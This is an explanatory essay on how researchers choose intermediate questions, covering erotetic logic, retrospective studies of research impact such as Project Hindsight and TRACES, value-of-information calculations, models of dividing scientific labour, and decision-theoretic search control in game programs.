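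Finally, a theory can suggest a question. When geneticists began to think that genes might act by controlling chemical reactions, they had a reason to look for mutants that could no longer make some nutrient. If the theory had been wrong, they would have lost that reason, though the search might still have turned up something useful.

Not every arrow fits one of these descriptions. Rouse says the early maps of linked traits were more than a curiosity because they promised to reveal something about biology more broadly, and that this promise was at first vague in many respects. A geneticist drawing the arrow at the time could have said the maps would probably help with something, but not exactly what.

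### Inquiry as a game of questions

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka tried to describe the search for useful questions more exactly. In his Interrogative Model of Inquiry, an Inquirer plays a game against Nature, which stands for any source of information. *The Interrogative Model of Inquiry and Inquiry Learning* describes the starting point as a background theory paired with a principal question that the Inquirer wants to answer. At each turn the Inquirer either draws a conclusion from what is already established or puts a smaller question to Nature and adds the answer to the premises. These smaller questions, which Hintikka calls operational questions, are the intermediate questions of his model. The Inquirer needs them because Nature usually can't answer the principal question directly. A laboratory can report whether a particular animal fell ill, but no single observation can show what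 causes a disease.

The game's only restriction on operational questions is that the Inquirer must already have established what a question presupposes. The Inquirer may not ask which bacterium causes a disease before showing that some bacterium does. This leaves an enormous number of permitted questions, most of them useless. Hintikka therefore distinguishes the rules that define the game from the strategies for playing it well. Someone who knows how the chess pieces move can play without breaking a rule and still lose every game. *The Interrogative Model of inquiry as a logic of scientific reasoning* applies the same idea to research, where a planned sequence of questions matters more than any one of them.

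### A search scenario

In Hintikka's model, questions bring in information, but the Inquirer never infers one question from another. Wiśniewski (2004), in *Erotetic Search Scenarios, Problem-Solving, and Deduction*, adds that kind of inference ("erotetic" means having to do with questions). He considers only questions whose possible answers one can list in advance, and calls these the direct answers. A question *Q* implies another question *Q*₁, given some premises, if it meets two conditions:

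1. Each direct answer to *Q*, together with the premises, guarantees that *Q*₁ has a true direct answer.
2. Each direct answer to *Q*₁, together with the premises, narrows the possible answers to *Q* to a smaller set, which must contain at least one answer.

The first condition prevents the inquirer from moving from a good question to one with no true answer. The second ensures that *Q*₁ is worth asking whatever the answer, because every answer rules something out.

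Wiśniewski builds a search scenario from such steps, a plan in the form of a tree. The tree starts from the main question and the premises, and divides wherever the inquirer asks a question, with one branch for each possible answer. Every path ends in an answer to the main question.

The simplest scenario in his paper uses only letters, but a medical example can illustrate it. Suppose the main question is whether a certain microbe causes a disease. Let *p* be the statement that it does, *q* the statement that the microbe is present in every patient, and *r* the statement that healthy animals given the microbe develop the disease. The premise is that *p* is true if and only if *q* and *r* are both true, which is a simplified version of the tests that bacteriologists adopted in the nineteenth century.

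Given this premise, the question whether *p* is true implies the question whether *q* and *r* are both true. It might seem that the inquirer could now go straight to asking whether *q* is true, but that step fails the second condition. If the answer is yes, *r* might still be true or false, so neither answer to "are both true?" has gone. Wiśniewski inserts a question with four possible answers: both are true, only *q* is, only *r* is, or neither is. Any of the four would settle whether both are true, so this step is valid. Learning whether *q* is true then rules out two of the four, so that step is valid too, and so is the one to *r*. The inquirer never has to ask anyone the four-way question, which only connects the others. What remains is a plan:

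- Ask whether the microbe is present in every patient.
- If it isn't, conclude that it doesn't cause the disease, and stop.
- If it is, ask whether healthy animals given the microbe develop the disease.
- If they do, conclude that it causes the disease. If they don't, conclude that it doesn't.

Wiśniewski proves that every scenario has what he calls the golden path property. If the main question has a true direct answer and the premises are true, at least one path leads to a true answer through true statements alone. The inquirer also never gets stuck, because the scenario provides for every possible answer.

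The proof does not protect against a false premise. Several different microbes can cause pneumonia, so none of them is present in every patient, and someone following the plan would wrongly rule out each one. Only the premise connects the patients and the animals to the cause of the disease, and it had to come from somebody who knew about diseases. Wiśniewski accepts this and says that designing a scenario for a particular field seems to require a logician and an expert to work together.

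The scenario also shows why Hintikka needed strategies as well as rules. An equally valid plan would begin with the animals and reach the same conclusion. But if hospital records are easy to check and the inquirer suspects that many patients don't carry the microbe, starting with the patients could avoid an experiment. That judgement depends on how much effort each step takes and how likely each answer is, and neither the goal nor the premise includes this information.

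A mechanical procedure can find all the intermediate questions in one narrow area, that of statements built from simpler ones with "and", "or", "not", "if" and "if and only if". Wiśniewski gives rules that replace a question about a compound statement with questions about its parts. The rules always finish, leaving only questions about the simplest statements. For example, the question might be whether it is true that if *p*, then *p* or *q*. Applying the rules shows that the answer "no" would require *p* to be both true and false, so the answer must be "yes", and the inquirer doesn't need to seek outside information. Wiśniewski shows that the rules give this result for every statement that is true by virtue of these connectives alone, though richer logics have no procedure that always finishes.

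Scientists rarely have a question in this form. The definition of implication suits links in which one answer is part of another, but it excludes most links in which one answer is only evidence for another. Before anyone found the syphilis bacterium, a strong seasonal pattern might have been evidence for a cause without ruling any out, and finding no pattern would have ruled out very little. Nobody could then have listed the possible answers to the question of what causes syphilis, either. Building a stock of flies isn't a question, so it has no direct answers. A graph limited to links that meet Wiśniewski's standard would leave out much of what researchers spend their time on.

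### Questions linked to everything

Some connections don't make a question worth asking. Brown uses the term "paper problems" for questions like the one about Descartes's evil demon, and says that anyone could draw a significance graph for one. Another of his examples is the problem set in a college physics course. Each problem has many connections to physics, but solving it is not significant research, since somebody already knows the answer.

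A defender of Kitcher could reply that an arrow requires more than a connection, because the answer to one question must help to answer the other. Learning that there is no demon would not help anyone decide whether a microbe causes a disease. Wiśniewski's second condition makes this reply precise. The question about the microbe doesn't directly imply the one about the demon, because neither "there is a demon" nor "there is no demon" rules out an answer to the question about the microbe.

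But a chain of valid steps can get around the condition. Magnus imagines a researcher who uses responsible and sophisticated methods to estimate how many times the letter "e" occurs in a university library. Let *b* be the statement that this number is even. The inquirer starts again from the question whether the microbe causes the disease, then forms a question with four possible answers: both *p* and *b* are true, only *p* is, only *b* is, or neither is. Each answer settles *p*, so this step is valid. Learning whether *b* is true rules out two of the four answers, so moving to that question is also valid. The inquirer has now moved from the cause of a disease to the letters in a library without breaking a rule, and could have reached the demon in the same way. The inquirer could count the letters, go on to the patients and the animals, and still have a search scenario that satisfies the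 definition.

Wiśniewski mentions a further condition that would exclude the count. In the scenarios he considers most useful, the final answer on each path depends on every statement along it, and would not follow if one were missing. The count fails this test because the patients and the animals settle the matter without it. But a researcher can apply the test only to a finished plan, when it is clear what the conclusion depends on. Halfway through a project, the researcher has to guess which results the final argument will use. Brown would instead exclude such questions at the start, by requiring that a question come from a real obstacle in somebody's work.

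### Links that nobody can draw yet

The opposite mistake is to miss a question that matters because nobody can yet see what it is linked to, as happened with Mendel's work on peas. Using a graph to avoid this mistake leads to a dilemma. As Magnus objects, nobody could draw a graph of the true links before doing the research. Researchers can draw a graph of the links people believe in, but in the nineteenth century that graph would have left out Mendel's work.

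Magnus offers Kitcher some help by appealing to curiosity. Basic research with no foreseeable use typically addresses a large question that people are curious about, and a community can use this curiosity to decide which basic research to support. Curiosity about heredity, for example, might have led a nineteenth-century community to pay for research on it. But the community would still have needed a way to choose an intermediate question, because curiosity about heredity was no reason to cross peas and count the offspring rather than study family resemblance or embryos.

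Rouse's history of genetics suggests one reason such links are hard to see in advance. He argues that before Morgan's work, ideas of heredity gave biologists no way to separate genes from the larger process by which an organism develops. They could ask where a particular gene was, and mean something definite by it, only after the breeding experiments had produced a set of distinct and related effects. On this account, nineteenth-century biologists lacked the concepts to state one of the linked questions clearly, rather than overlooking a link between two questions they already had. A procedure that searched every connection among the questions of the time would also have missed the link, because one of the questions was not among them. Wiśniewski's scenarios have a similar limit, since they begin with a list of possible answers.

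The dilemma is less severe for an individual than for a community. Mendel presumably thought that his crosses would reveal something about heredity, so a graph of his own beliefs would have contained the arrow. But a graph that includes every arrow at least one investigator believes in will also include the arrows of every crank. Someone distributing money has to decide which of these arrows to take seriously, perhaps by giving each a probability. Mendel's might have received a low probability, which is better than being left out and may even have been reasonable at the time.

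### Tracing links backwards

Another way to learn about links is to start with successes and ask what led to them. The US Defense Department did this in *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969). Teams of specialists studied 20 recent weapon systems and pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a transport aircraft and a howitzer. They compared each with an earlier system that did roughly the same job, looked for science and technology that the earlier one had not used, and traced it back to its origins. They counted "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work of examining or testing it. The teams had about three months for each system, went back only as far as the end of the Second World War, and identified 710 events.

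Sherwin and Isenson's *Project Hindsight* reported that a system's improvements over its predecessor came largely from the combined effect of many innovations, only 10 per cent of which existed when engineers designed the predecessor. Of the events studied, 61 per cent had been aimed at the needs of a specific system, and more than 85 per cent of the technological events came after a group concerned with applications had defined the problem. Basic research directed at an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a system, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. The project became famous because its teams classified only about 0.3 per cent of the events as undirected science.

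The National Science Foundation, which funds a great deal of undirected research, sponsored a reply called TRACES. Its researchers traced the histories of five civilian innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder, with no limit on how far back they could go. They classified about 70 per cent of the events as non-mission research, defined as work motivated by the search for knowledge without special regard for its application. About 70 per cent of these non-mission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38 per cent of the mission-oriented events, which were aimed at a specific application.

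People often attribute the disagreement to the difference in time span, and we can use the TRACES figures to estimate how much of it that explains. Of every 100 events, 70 were non-mission, and about 21 of those fell within the last 20 years. If the other 30 events were spread over time as the mission-oriented ones were, about 19 of them fell within the same period. A 20-year limit would therefore have reduced the non-mission share from 70 per cent to slightly more than half. That is a large reduction, but the remaining share is still far above 0.3 per cent.

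Other differences in design must explain much of the rest. The Hindsight teams counted only what made a new system better than an old one, so they left out any science that both systems relied on. The TRACES researchers included that science because they asked about everything an innovation depended on. They also stopped counting when the innovation appeared, and so missed the engineering that improved it afterwards, while the Hindsight teams studied military systems that had already been through several generations. Each TRACES team also classified its own events without a detailed common standard, and a researcher who read "for a specific application" strictly would have put many borderline cases in the non-mission group. The two projects therefore answered different questions. Hindsight is more useful to a manager who wants a better torpedo in ten years, and TRACES to one who wants to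 know what kinds of research make new industries possible.

Each study also supported the interests of the agency that paid for it. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, takes the Defense Department's side and accuses the National Science Foundation of using very unscientific studies to discredit an objective analysis. His complaint has some basis, because the classification in TRACES was loose. But in the preface to Hindsight's final report, the Department's own Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledges that the project did not examine the role of basic science, and reaffirms the Department's commitment to funding it.

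Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps applied the method to medicine in *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976). They took ten major advances in the treatment of heart and lung disease and, with the help of many consultants, selected 529 articles that had been essential to them. For 41 per cent of these articles, the researchers had no clinical aim when they did the work. Comroe and Dripps also classified about 62 per cent of the articles as basic research, but they included any study that looked for the mechanism behind an effect, even in patients, so a narrower definition would have given a lower figure. The 41 per cent is more relevant to someone choosing questions, because it concerns what researchers were trying to do at the time. It suggests that supporting only work with a stated medical purpose would have excluded a good deal of what later proved essential.

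In all these studies, people who knew the outcome decided which earlier work had mattered. In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones avoided this by measuring the shortest chains of citations between 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles. An article that a patent cites directly is one step away, and an article cited by that article is two steps away. Of the articles cited at least once, 80 per cent were connected to a later patent, and 61 per cent of patents were connected to an earlier article. The typical distance was two to four steps.

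Their results show that research and invention are closely connected. But if four out of five cited articles lead to some patent, knowing that an article does so is little help in choosing between it and another. An inventor may also cite an article either because the invention would have been impossible without it or because a lawyer wanted the background covered, and the citation chain is equally long in both cases. With long enough chains, almost everything is linked to something useful, which is a milder form of Brown's complaint about the demon.

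### What a chooser could have known

None of these studies shows which questions a researcher should have chosen at the time, even if every link they traced is real. They start with successes and count how many had some feature, such as being aimed at a specific need. But a researcher choosing a question needs to know how often questions with that feature succeed.

The share of successful projects that were aimed at a need can be very different from the share of aimed projects that succeeded. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 projects contribute to a successful system, and that 61 of those 100 were aimed at a specific need, as in Hindsight. If 300 of the 1,000 were aimed at a need, about 20 per cent of those succeeded, compared with about 6 per cent of the others, and aiming looks like a good policy. If 900 were aimed at a need, only about 7 per cent of those succeeded, compared with 39 per cent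 of the others, and aiming looks like a bad policy. Because the 61 per cent figure fits both cases, one would have to count the projects that led nowhere to know which case is closer to the truth.

The Hindsight report does make one comparison of this kind. The Defense Department had provided about 60 per cent of the relevant research money, but 95 per cent of the knowledge it used came from work it had supported. This is better evidence than the 61 per cent, because it compares results with spending. But other agencies and companies were mostly not trying to build weapons, so we would expect their money to contribute less to weapons. The comparison also concerns who paid for the research, and doesn't help a researcher choose between two questions.

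A link also looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time. Anyone tracing modern genetics to its origins will arrive at Mendel, but the trace leaves out the other people who were breeding plants and animals in the same decades, some of whom may have had equally good reasons for their work. Research may also turn out to matter for a different reason than the one that got it funded. The physicist David Goodstein, reviewing Kitcher's book in American Scientist, traces much of the prosperity of the 1990s to pure research from decades earlier, and remarks that people had justified much of that research by the Cold War. He also points out that the history of science has no control group. We can't rerun the twentieth century with different questions to see whether it would have gone better.

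For a more useful record, researchers would write down, before the results were known, which larger question they expected each project to help with, how, and how likely they thought that was. Someone would later check what happened to all the projects, including the failures. The lags that the Hindsight teams found suggest how long this would take. An assessor who stopped after ten years would have seen many of the benefits of directed research, but would have marked as failures some undirected projects that became useful only after 20 years.

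## Weighing one intermediate question against another

A researcher could estimate how often questions of a certain kind succeed from a record of past projects that included the failures. To choose between two questions, she would still have to combine their chances of success with what success is worth, the resources each attempt requires and what she would do with the answer. One way to combine them is to calculate the value of information, which is the expected gain from having an answer before deciding.

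Suppose a health service has to decide whether to adopt a new treatment that has an even chance of working. Adopting it is worth 100 if it works and −60 if it doesn't, and rejecting it is worth 0. On present knowledge the service should adopt it, because the expected value is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20. If a study could first show whether the treatment works, the service would adopt it only if it did, which raises the expected value to 0.5 × 100 = 50. The answer is therefore worth 50 − 20 = 30, and the service should pay up to that much for the study.

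Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea to work by Howard in 1966. In general:

value of information = Σ *p*(*e*) × max *EU*(*a* | *e*) − max *EU*(*a*)

Here *EU*(*a*) is the expected utility of option *a* on present beliefs, and *EU*(*a* | *e*) is its expected utility after answer *e*. The sum runs over the possible answers, and each "max" is the expected utility of the best option available at that point. Subtracting the cost of getting the answer gives its net value.

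The calculation is as mechanical as the arbitrator's, and it needs as much settled in advance. Someone must already have said what the outcomes are worth, how likely each answer is and what the study costs. The answer must also be able to affect a decision. If the service had already signed a contract to buy the treatment, the study would be worth nothing to it, however many patients had the disease. The seasonal figures on syphilis lost their value for a similar reason, because they could no longer change where investigators looked for the cause.

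Questions that people ask out of curiosity can still involve decisions, even if nobody plans to do anything with the answer. A community can value having the answer, and investigators then have to decide how to get it. An intermediate result is valuable to them if it brings the answer closer or shows them that they should try another way. Some rules for choosing experiments avoid the need for a decision by scoring an experiment on how much uncertainty it removes.

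### Three lemmas and two goals

A mathematician wants to prove a theorem that is worth 100 to her. She can prove it from lemmas A1 and A2 together, or from lemma B alone. She gives herself a 0.5 chance of proving A1, 0.8 for A2 and 0.3 for B, and she treats these chances as independent. She can attempt each lemma once and can stop whenever she likes. Each attempt subtracts 10 from her total.

If she considers only route A, she should begin with A1. She spends 10, and half the time she goes on to A2, where she spends another 10 for a 0.8 chance of 100. Her expected gain is −10 + 0.5 × (80 − 10) = 25. Beginning with A2 would give 22, because she would more often make both attempts. Lemma B on its own gives 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. Route A is therefore better than route B when each is considered alone, which might suggest starting with A1.

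But if one route fails, she can try the other. To compare complete plans, she works backwards from the last decision:

- If she starts with B, she pays 10, reaches the theorem with a chance of 0.3, and otherwise falls back on route A, which is worth 25. The plan is worth −10 + 30 + 0.7 × 25 = 37.5.
- If she starts with A1 and fails, she falls back on B, which is worth 20. If she succeeds, she should attempt A2 and keep B in reserve, which is worth −10 + 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 74. The plan is worth −10 + 0.5 × 74 + 0.5 × 20 = 37.
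- If she starts with A2, the same reasoning gives 34.

She should therefore start with B, although it belongs to the weaker route and is the lemma she is least likely to prove. All three plans give her the same 0.58 chance of reaching the theorem, so they differ only in what she can expect to spend: 20.5 if she starts with B, 21 with A1 and 24 with A2. Starting with B is best because a single attempt at it takes little effort and has a fair chance of making the work on A1 and A2 unnecessary.

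Now suppose that A2 would also help with a second goal, and that proving it is worth an extra *w* whatever happens to the theorem. Nothing else changes. The best plan beginning with each lemma is then worth:

| First step | *w* = 0 | *w* = 6 | *w* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | **37.5** | 39.2 | 41 |
| A1 | 37 | **39.4** | 41 |
| A2 | 34 | 38.8 | **42** |

At *w* = 6 the mathematician should start with A1, even though A1 alone does nothing for the second goal. She is then more likely to reach A2, because if she started with B and succeeded, she would have no reason to attempt A2. At *w* = 10, A2 is valuable enough to come first. The best first step changes from B to A1 when *w* passes about 4.2, and from A1 to A2 at 7.5. A new goal worth less than a tenth of the old one can therefore reverse the order of the lemmas. This means she can't tell where to begin if her community says only that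 the theorem matters a great deal and the second goal matters slightly.

The order is fragile mainly because the plans are close in value. At *w* = 6, someone who started with B would lose about 0.2 out of 39, and at *w* = 10 would lose 1 out of 42. Errors about the chances also lead to small losses. If B's chance were 0.25 instead of 0.3, she should start with A1 even at *w* = 0, but she would lose only 0.25 by starting with B. Few mathematicians could reliably tell those two chances apart. In a case like this, the goals may not settle the best first step, but the choice among the leading candidates doesn't matter much.

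### Complements and substitutes

In the example, the worth of an intermediate question depends on which other questions can be answered, so significance does not simply pass down the arrows of Kitcher's graph, with each question receiving a share from the goals above it. A1 and A2 are complements, because each is worth more with the other. At *w* = 0 neither is worth attempting if the other is out of reach, and together they are worth 25. Route A and route B are substitutes, because having one makes the other worth less. They are worth 25 and 20 separately, but the best plan that uses both is worth 37.5 rather than 45.

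So A2 doesn't have a fixed share of the theorem's significance, even though the arrow from the theorem to A2 is always there. If the mathematician has proved A1 and not yet tried B, the chance to attempt A2 raises the value of her position from 20 to 74. If she has failed to prove A1, or has already proved B, the chance is worth nothing.

One could instead measure a lemma's significance by how much worse off she would be without it. Without B, the value of her best plan falls from 37.5 to 25, so B contributes 12.5. Without A1 or without A2, it falls to 20, so each of those contributes 17.5. These contributions add up to 47.5, more than the whole plan is worth, because A1 and A2 each get credit for what they achieve only together. B also contributes the least, but she should attempt it first. So how much a question matters does not determine how soon someone should take it up, even if its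 derived significance is measured perfectly.

Hay and colleagues give an example that rules out a class of scoring rules. There are three options. One is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, another is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the third has a known value. One can find out exactly what either uncertain option is worth before choosing, but each check subtracts 0.2 from the total. If the known option is worth 0, it is best to check the option with the wider spread first, which gives an expected value of 1.05, net of checks, against 1.01 for checking the other first. If the known option is worth 1, it is best to check the narrower option first, which gives 1.20 against 1.14, even though neither uncertain option has changed.

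This contrasts with a well-known theorem about slot machines with unknown payouts. Under certain conditions, a gambler can score each machine without considering the others and always play the one with the highest score. Hay and colleagues show that no such scores exist for choosing what to find out before a decision. A funding agency would be assuming that such scores exist if it rated every proposal on its own merits and then worked down the list.

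### When a little information is worth nothing

Research often produces weak evidence, which is worth nothing if it could not change a decision. In the example of the health service, suppose a small study would be right 60 per cent of the time, whether or not the treatment works. If the result is positive, the service adopts the treatment, as it was going to anyway. If it is negative, the chance that the treatment works falls to 0.4, and adopting it is still worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 60 = 4, which is better than rejecting it. Neither result would change the decision, so the study is worth nothing. It would have to be right more than 62.5 per cent of the time to have any value.

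A second, independent study of the same kind would also be worth nothing by itself. But if both are negative, the chance that the treatment works falls to about 0.31, and the service should reject it. Together the two studies are worth 2.8. They are complements, like A1 and A2, even though both provide evidence on the same question.

In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general result of this kind. Under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has zero marginal value. Chade and Schlee (2001) set out these conditions in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*. The amount of information can grow continuously from zero, as when a firm spends more hours on market research. The possible states of the world and the possible research results are both finite in number. A single choice is best with no information, and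 as information increases from zero, the chances of each result and the best response to it change smoothly. If more information is eventually worth something, its value must then rise at an increasing rate over some range. Someone who pays a constant price per unit of information will therefore buy either a substantial amount or none, and people will tend to specialize in producing it.

The result can fail when two options are tied. If adopting a treatment that didn't work were worth −100 instead of −60, the service would have no preference between adopting and rejecting, and even a study that was right 51 per cent of the time would be worth 1. The result can also fail when a finding is rare but conclusive, as Chade and Schlee show. Suppose a test never gives a negative result for a treatment that works, and gives one only 5 per cent of the time for a treatment that doesn't. With the original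 values, this test is worth 0.5 × 0.05 × 60 = 1.5, while the study that was right 60 per cent of the time was worth nothing. A study with a small chance of settling a question can therefore be a better choice than one that will only shift opinion slightly.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows how much depends on how one measures the amount of information. He measures it by how far a study can be expected to move someone's beliefs. If a person can choose the most useful study of any given size, even a very small amount of information has positive marginal value, and that marginal value never rises as the amount grows. This is because a small amount can always take the form of a small chance of learning a great deal. If the study is instead the least useful of its size, a small amount is almost always worthless. Researchers are presumably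 somewhere in between, since they can design a study with a decision in mind but can't arrange for whatever evidence they like.

Sometimes one can identify a worthless study without knowing the goals it is meant to serve. In *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, De Lara and Gilotte give a condition on the research alone that guarantees zero marginal value for a small amount of it, whatever anyone wants. If the condition fails, a little information is worth having under some set of preferences, and one has to ask whether the people concerned have those preferences.

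### Why a group should not all take the best question

The mathematician attempts one lemma at a time, but a research community can attempt several at once. Suppose she has a colleague, and *w* is 0 again. If one of them attempts B while the other attempts A1, they may waste an attempt, and the value of the plan falls from 37.5 to 34.5. But they finish in 1.35 rounds of work on average instead of 2.05. Dividing the work is better if each round of delay reduces the plan's value by more than about 4.3. Having both attempt B could easily be worse than either plan, because if B is false, neither of them will prove it.

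The search for Kitcher's dog had this structure, since several people searching the likelier route would have found little more than one person would. He adds a version in which the family members come home one at a time and never meet to make a plan. Each leaves a note about the searches already under way, so the next person can go where help is most useful. New scientists could likewise look at what others in a field are doing before they choose a problem. Kitcher doubts that many scientists are so high-minded, and few say they are pursuing an unpromising line for the good of the community.

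In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) describes chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess at structures and build models. Everyone agrees that an individual chemist is more likely to succeed with crystallography, so they all choose it, and they are still working on the problem. The community needs to consider how each method's chance of success grows as more people use it.

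The first few people to work on a method may make the most difference to its chance of success. Kitcher writes the chance that method *i* succeeds with *n* workers as *p*ᵢ × (1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p*ᵢ is the chance with unlimited workers and *k* measures how quickly the chance rises as workers are added. He assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so the chance that one of them does is the sum of their separate chances. With *N* workers, the best number to put on the better method is (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / (2*k*), as long as that is less than *N*.

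With *p*₁ = 0.6, *p*₂ = 0.3 and *k* = 0.1, 20 chemists who all use crystallography have a 0.52 chance of finding the structure. The best division puts 13 on crystallography and 7 on models, which raises the chance to 0.59. The weaker method gets about a third of the chemists because a fourteenth crystallographer would add slightly less to the chance of success than the seventh model-builder does.

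Chemists can divide themselves between the methods without anyone assigning them. If the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the discoverer, some chemists will leave the crowded method because their chances of winning are better with the other. With these numbers, they stop moving when 18 are on crystallography and 2 on models, which gives a 0.56 chance of success. Competition for the prize achieves about half of the possible improvement. Kitcher shows that prize-seekers can come much closer to the best division when each method's chance of success rises quickly with effort and the methods are nearly equal in promise.

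Other methods achieve little until enough people use them. In Kitcher's formula for this case, the chance of success rises slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off. Suppose each method needs 8 of the 20 chemists to reach its full chance of success. With 12 on one and 8 on the other, the community has a 0.9 chance of success, compared with 0.6 if everyone uses crystallography. But when everyone uses crystallography, each chemist has a 0.03 chance of the prize, and one who switched to models alone would have only about 0.013, so nobody moves. If a laboratory director moved four people to models together, each would have a 0.0375 chance, and others would follow. The problem of weak evidence recurs here in a different form, since a little effort on the second method is nearly useless and a larger amount is very valuable.

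These models are simple, and philosophers disagree about how much they show. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg reports that when he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two of the key assumptions made by Kitcher and Michael Strevens, the models' behaviour changed qualitatively. They preferred to model scientists exploring a landscape of research approaches whose payoffs are unknown at the start. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, reply that Weisberg and Muldoon had not established epistemic reasons for dividing the labour, and that deliberately looking for novel approaches need not be the best strategy. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, raises the more practical difficulty that trained scientists are hard to move from one method to another. He therefore thinks that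 institutions, especially through training and recruitment, influence how scientists are distributed, along with any invisible hand.

The arithmetic above still shows that a community that ranked its questions perfectly and gave everyone the top one could do worse than a community with a less accurate ranking whose members spread out. To decide how far to spread out, a community would need to know how each method responds to extra workers, which the ranking doesn't include.

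### The cost of weighing

Working out the best plan takes effort too. The mathematician can compare the plans for three lemmas in a few minutes, but 20 lemmas could be attempted in more than two billion billion orders. At *w* = 0, she would have lost only 0.5 by simply beginning with the better route, so the comparison is not worth making if the effort of finding out that B should come first outweighs that loss.

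This suggests applying the same theory to thinking. Hay and colleagues report that Matheson did so in 1968, and that the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using the idea to control a chess program's search. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it further from the late 1980s. Before a game program chooses a move, it has to choose which sequences of moves to examine. Russell and Wefald treat each step of examination as using computation to gain information. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2018) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the final decision from performing it and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. Stopping has a value of zero, so one should stop when no computation has a positive value.

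Hay and colleagues prove a limit on how much computation is worthwhile. If every computation costs the same amount *c*, the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by *c*. A complete answer about the treatment is worth 30 to the health service, so if it could learn only through analyses costing 1 each, it should expect to do at most 30.

That limit holds only on average, and a particular case can run longer. In another of their examples, one option succeeds half the time, and the other succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. Each simulated success of the uncertain option doubles the odds that it is the better one, and each failure halves them. If simulations take little enough effort, the best policy is to continue as long as successes and failures are nearly equal, and with bad luck they can stay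 nearly equal for any length of time. A researcher who has put more effort into choosing a question than the choice was worth may therefore have made no mistake.

Calculating a computation's exact value requires knowing the best way to continue after it, which is what one was trying to find out. Russell and Wefald's usual shortcut is to evaluate each step as if it were the last. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), they show that this assumption is untenable in general. It makes a program stop too early, because changing a decision often takes several computations. For example, if each of the two weak studies costs 1, the service would reject the first under the shortcut, because that study can't change the decision by itself. But the service could do the first study and add the second only if the first was negative, which costs 1.5 on average and is worth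 2.8.

The shortcut can stop too early but not too late. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever it recommends another computation, the best policy would also continue. A researcher using it could therefore trust a recommendation to continue, but should be suspicious of a recommendation to stop, especially if several weak results might add up to a strong one.

A deeper difficulty is that deciding how to think also takes thought, and so does deciding how to decide that. Thorstad's *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022) illustrates this regress with saving for retirement. A person can choose an amount to save, a way of choosing the amount, or a way of choosing among those ways, and each added level looks like the same kind of improvement. But the effort needed to solve these problems rises rapidly from level to level, and the benefits soon shrink. Some theorists have proved that under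 certain assumptions the series converges on a limit, or that higher levels eventually lead back to the same action. Thorstad observes that such long chains seem far removed from the problems that people with limited time face.

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid the regress by changing what has to be optimal. They point out that choosing computations is often harder than making the original decision. So they ask which program would do best on a given machine across the situations it will meet, rather than requiring a program to find the best deliberation each time. The designer does the difficult reasoning once, in advance, and the resulting procedure is mechanical.

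Practical systems use a similar approach without a proof that the resulting program is the best one. Russell describes one for the board game Othello in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990). The program repeatedly performs the computation with the highest estimated net value, stops when none is positive, and makes the move that then looks best. Simple tests exclude positions that could not change the choice of move, and the program looks up some quantities in precomputed tables. It won six of eight games against a standard search that looked six moves ahead, and examined about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games is a small sample, but the saving in computation is large. Callaway and colleagues had a program learn an approximation to the value of computation. The program came close to the best possible performance on three kinds of problem, and was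 still useful in an emergency management scenario when they counted its deliberation against it.

These successes depend on having many similar decisions. Russell's program used statistics about Othello positions to estimate what another step of search might reveal, and the game's rules defined winning. A mathematician can't look up how often lemmas like B turn out to be provable unless someone has recorded enough attempts at them. If a second goal then makes A2 more valuable, a mathematician who relies on estimates fitted only to the first goal will still choose B.

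## Choosing the next lemma

Mathematics is the clearest test of whether a procedure can choose intermediate questions. A mathematician can state exactly what she wants to prove, and if she writes her proof in a formal language, a program called a proof assistant can check every step. She doesn't have to wait 20 years to learn whether a lemma helped. If no procedure could choose well under these conditions, it would be surprising to find one that could in medicine or genetics.

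### What logic rules out

Knowing when to give up on a lemma would help her. Suppose she could compute, from the length of any statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some". She could then list every string of symbols up to that length and check whether any of them proved the statement. If none did, the statement would have no proof. This would be a method for deciding whether a given statement is provable, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that there is no such method. So any limit she could compute from a statement's length would be too low for some theorem.

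In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen showed how to turn any first-order proof that uses lemmas into one that doesn't. The new proof contains only pieces of the theorem, with particular terms filled in, so someone searching for it has far fewer statements to consider. But it can be enormously longer. If a proof uses a lemma twice, and the proof of that lemma uses another lemma twice, and so on for 20 levels, writing everything out requires about a million copies of the last lemma's proof.

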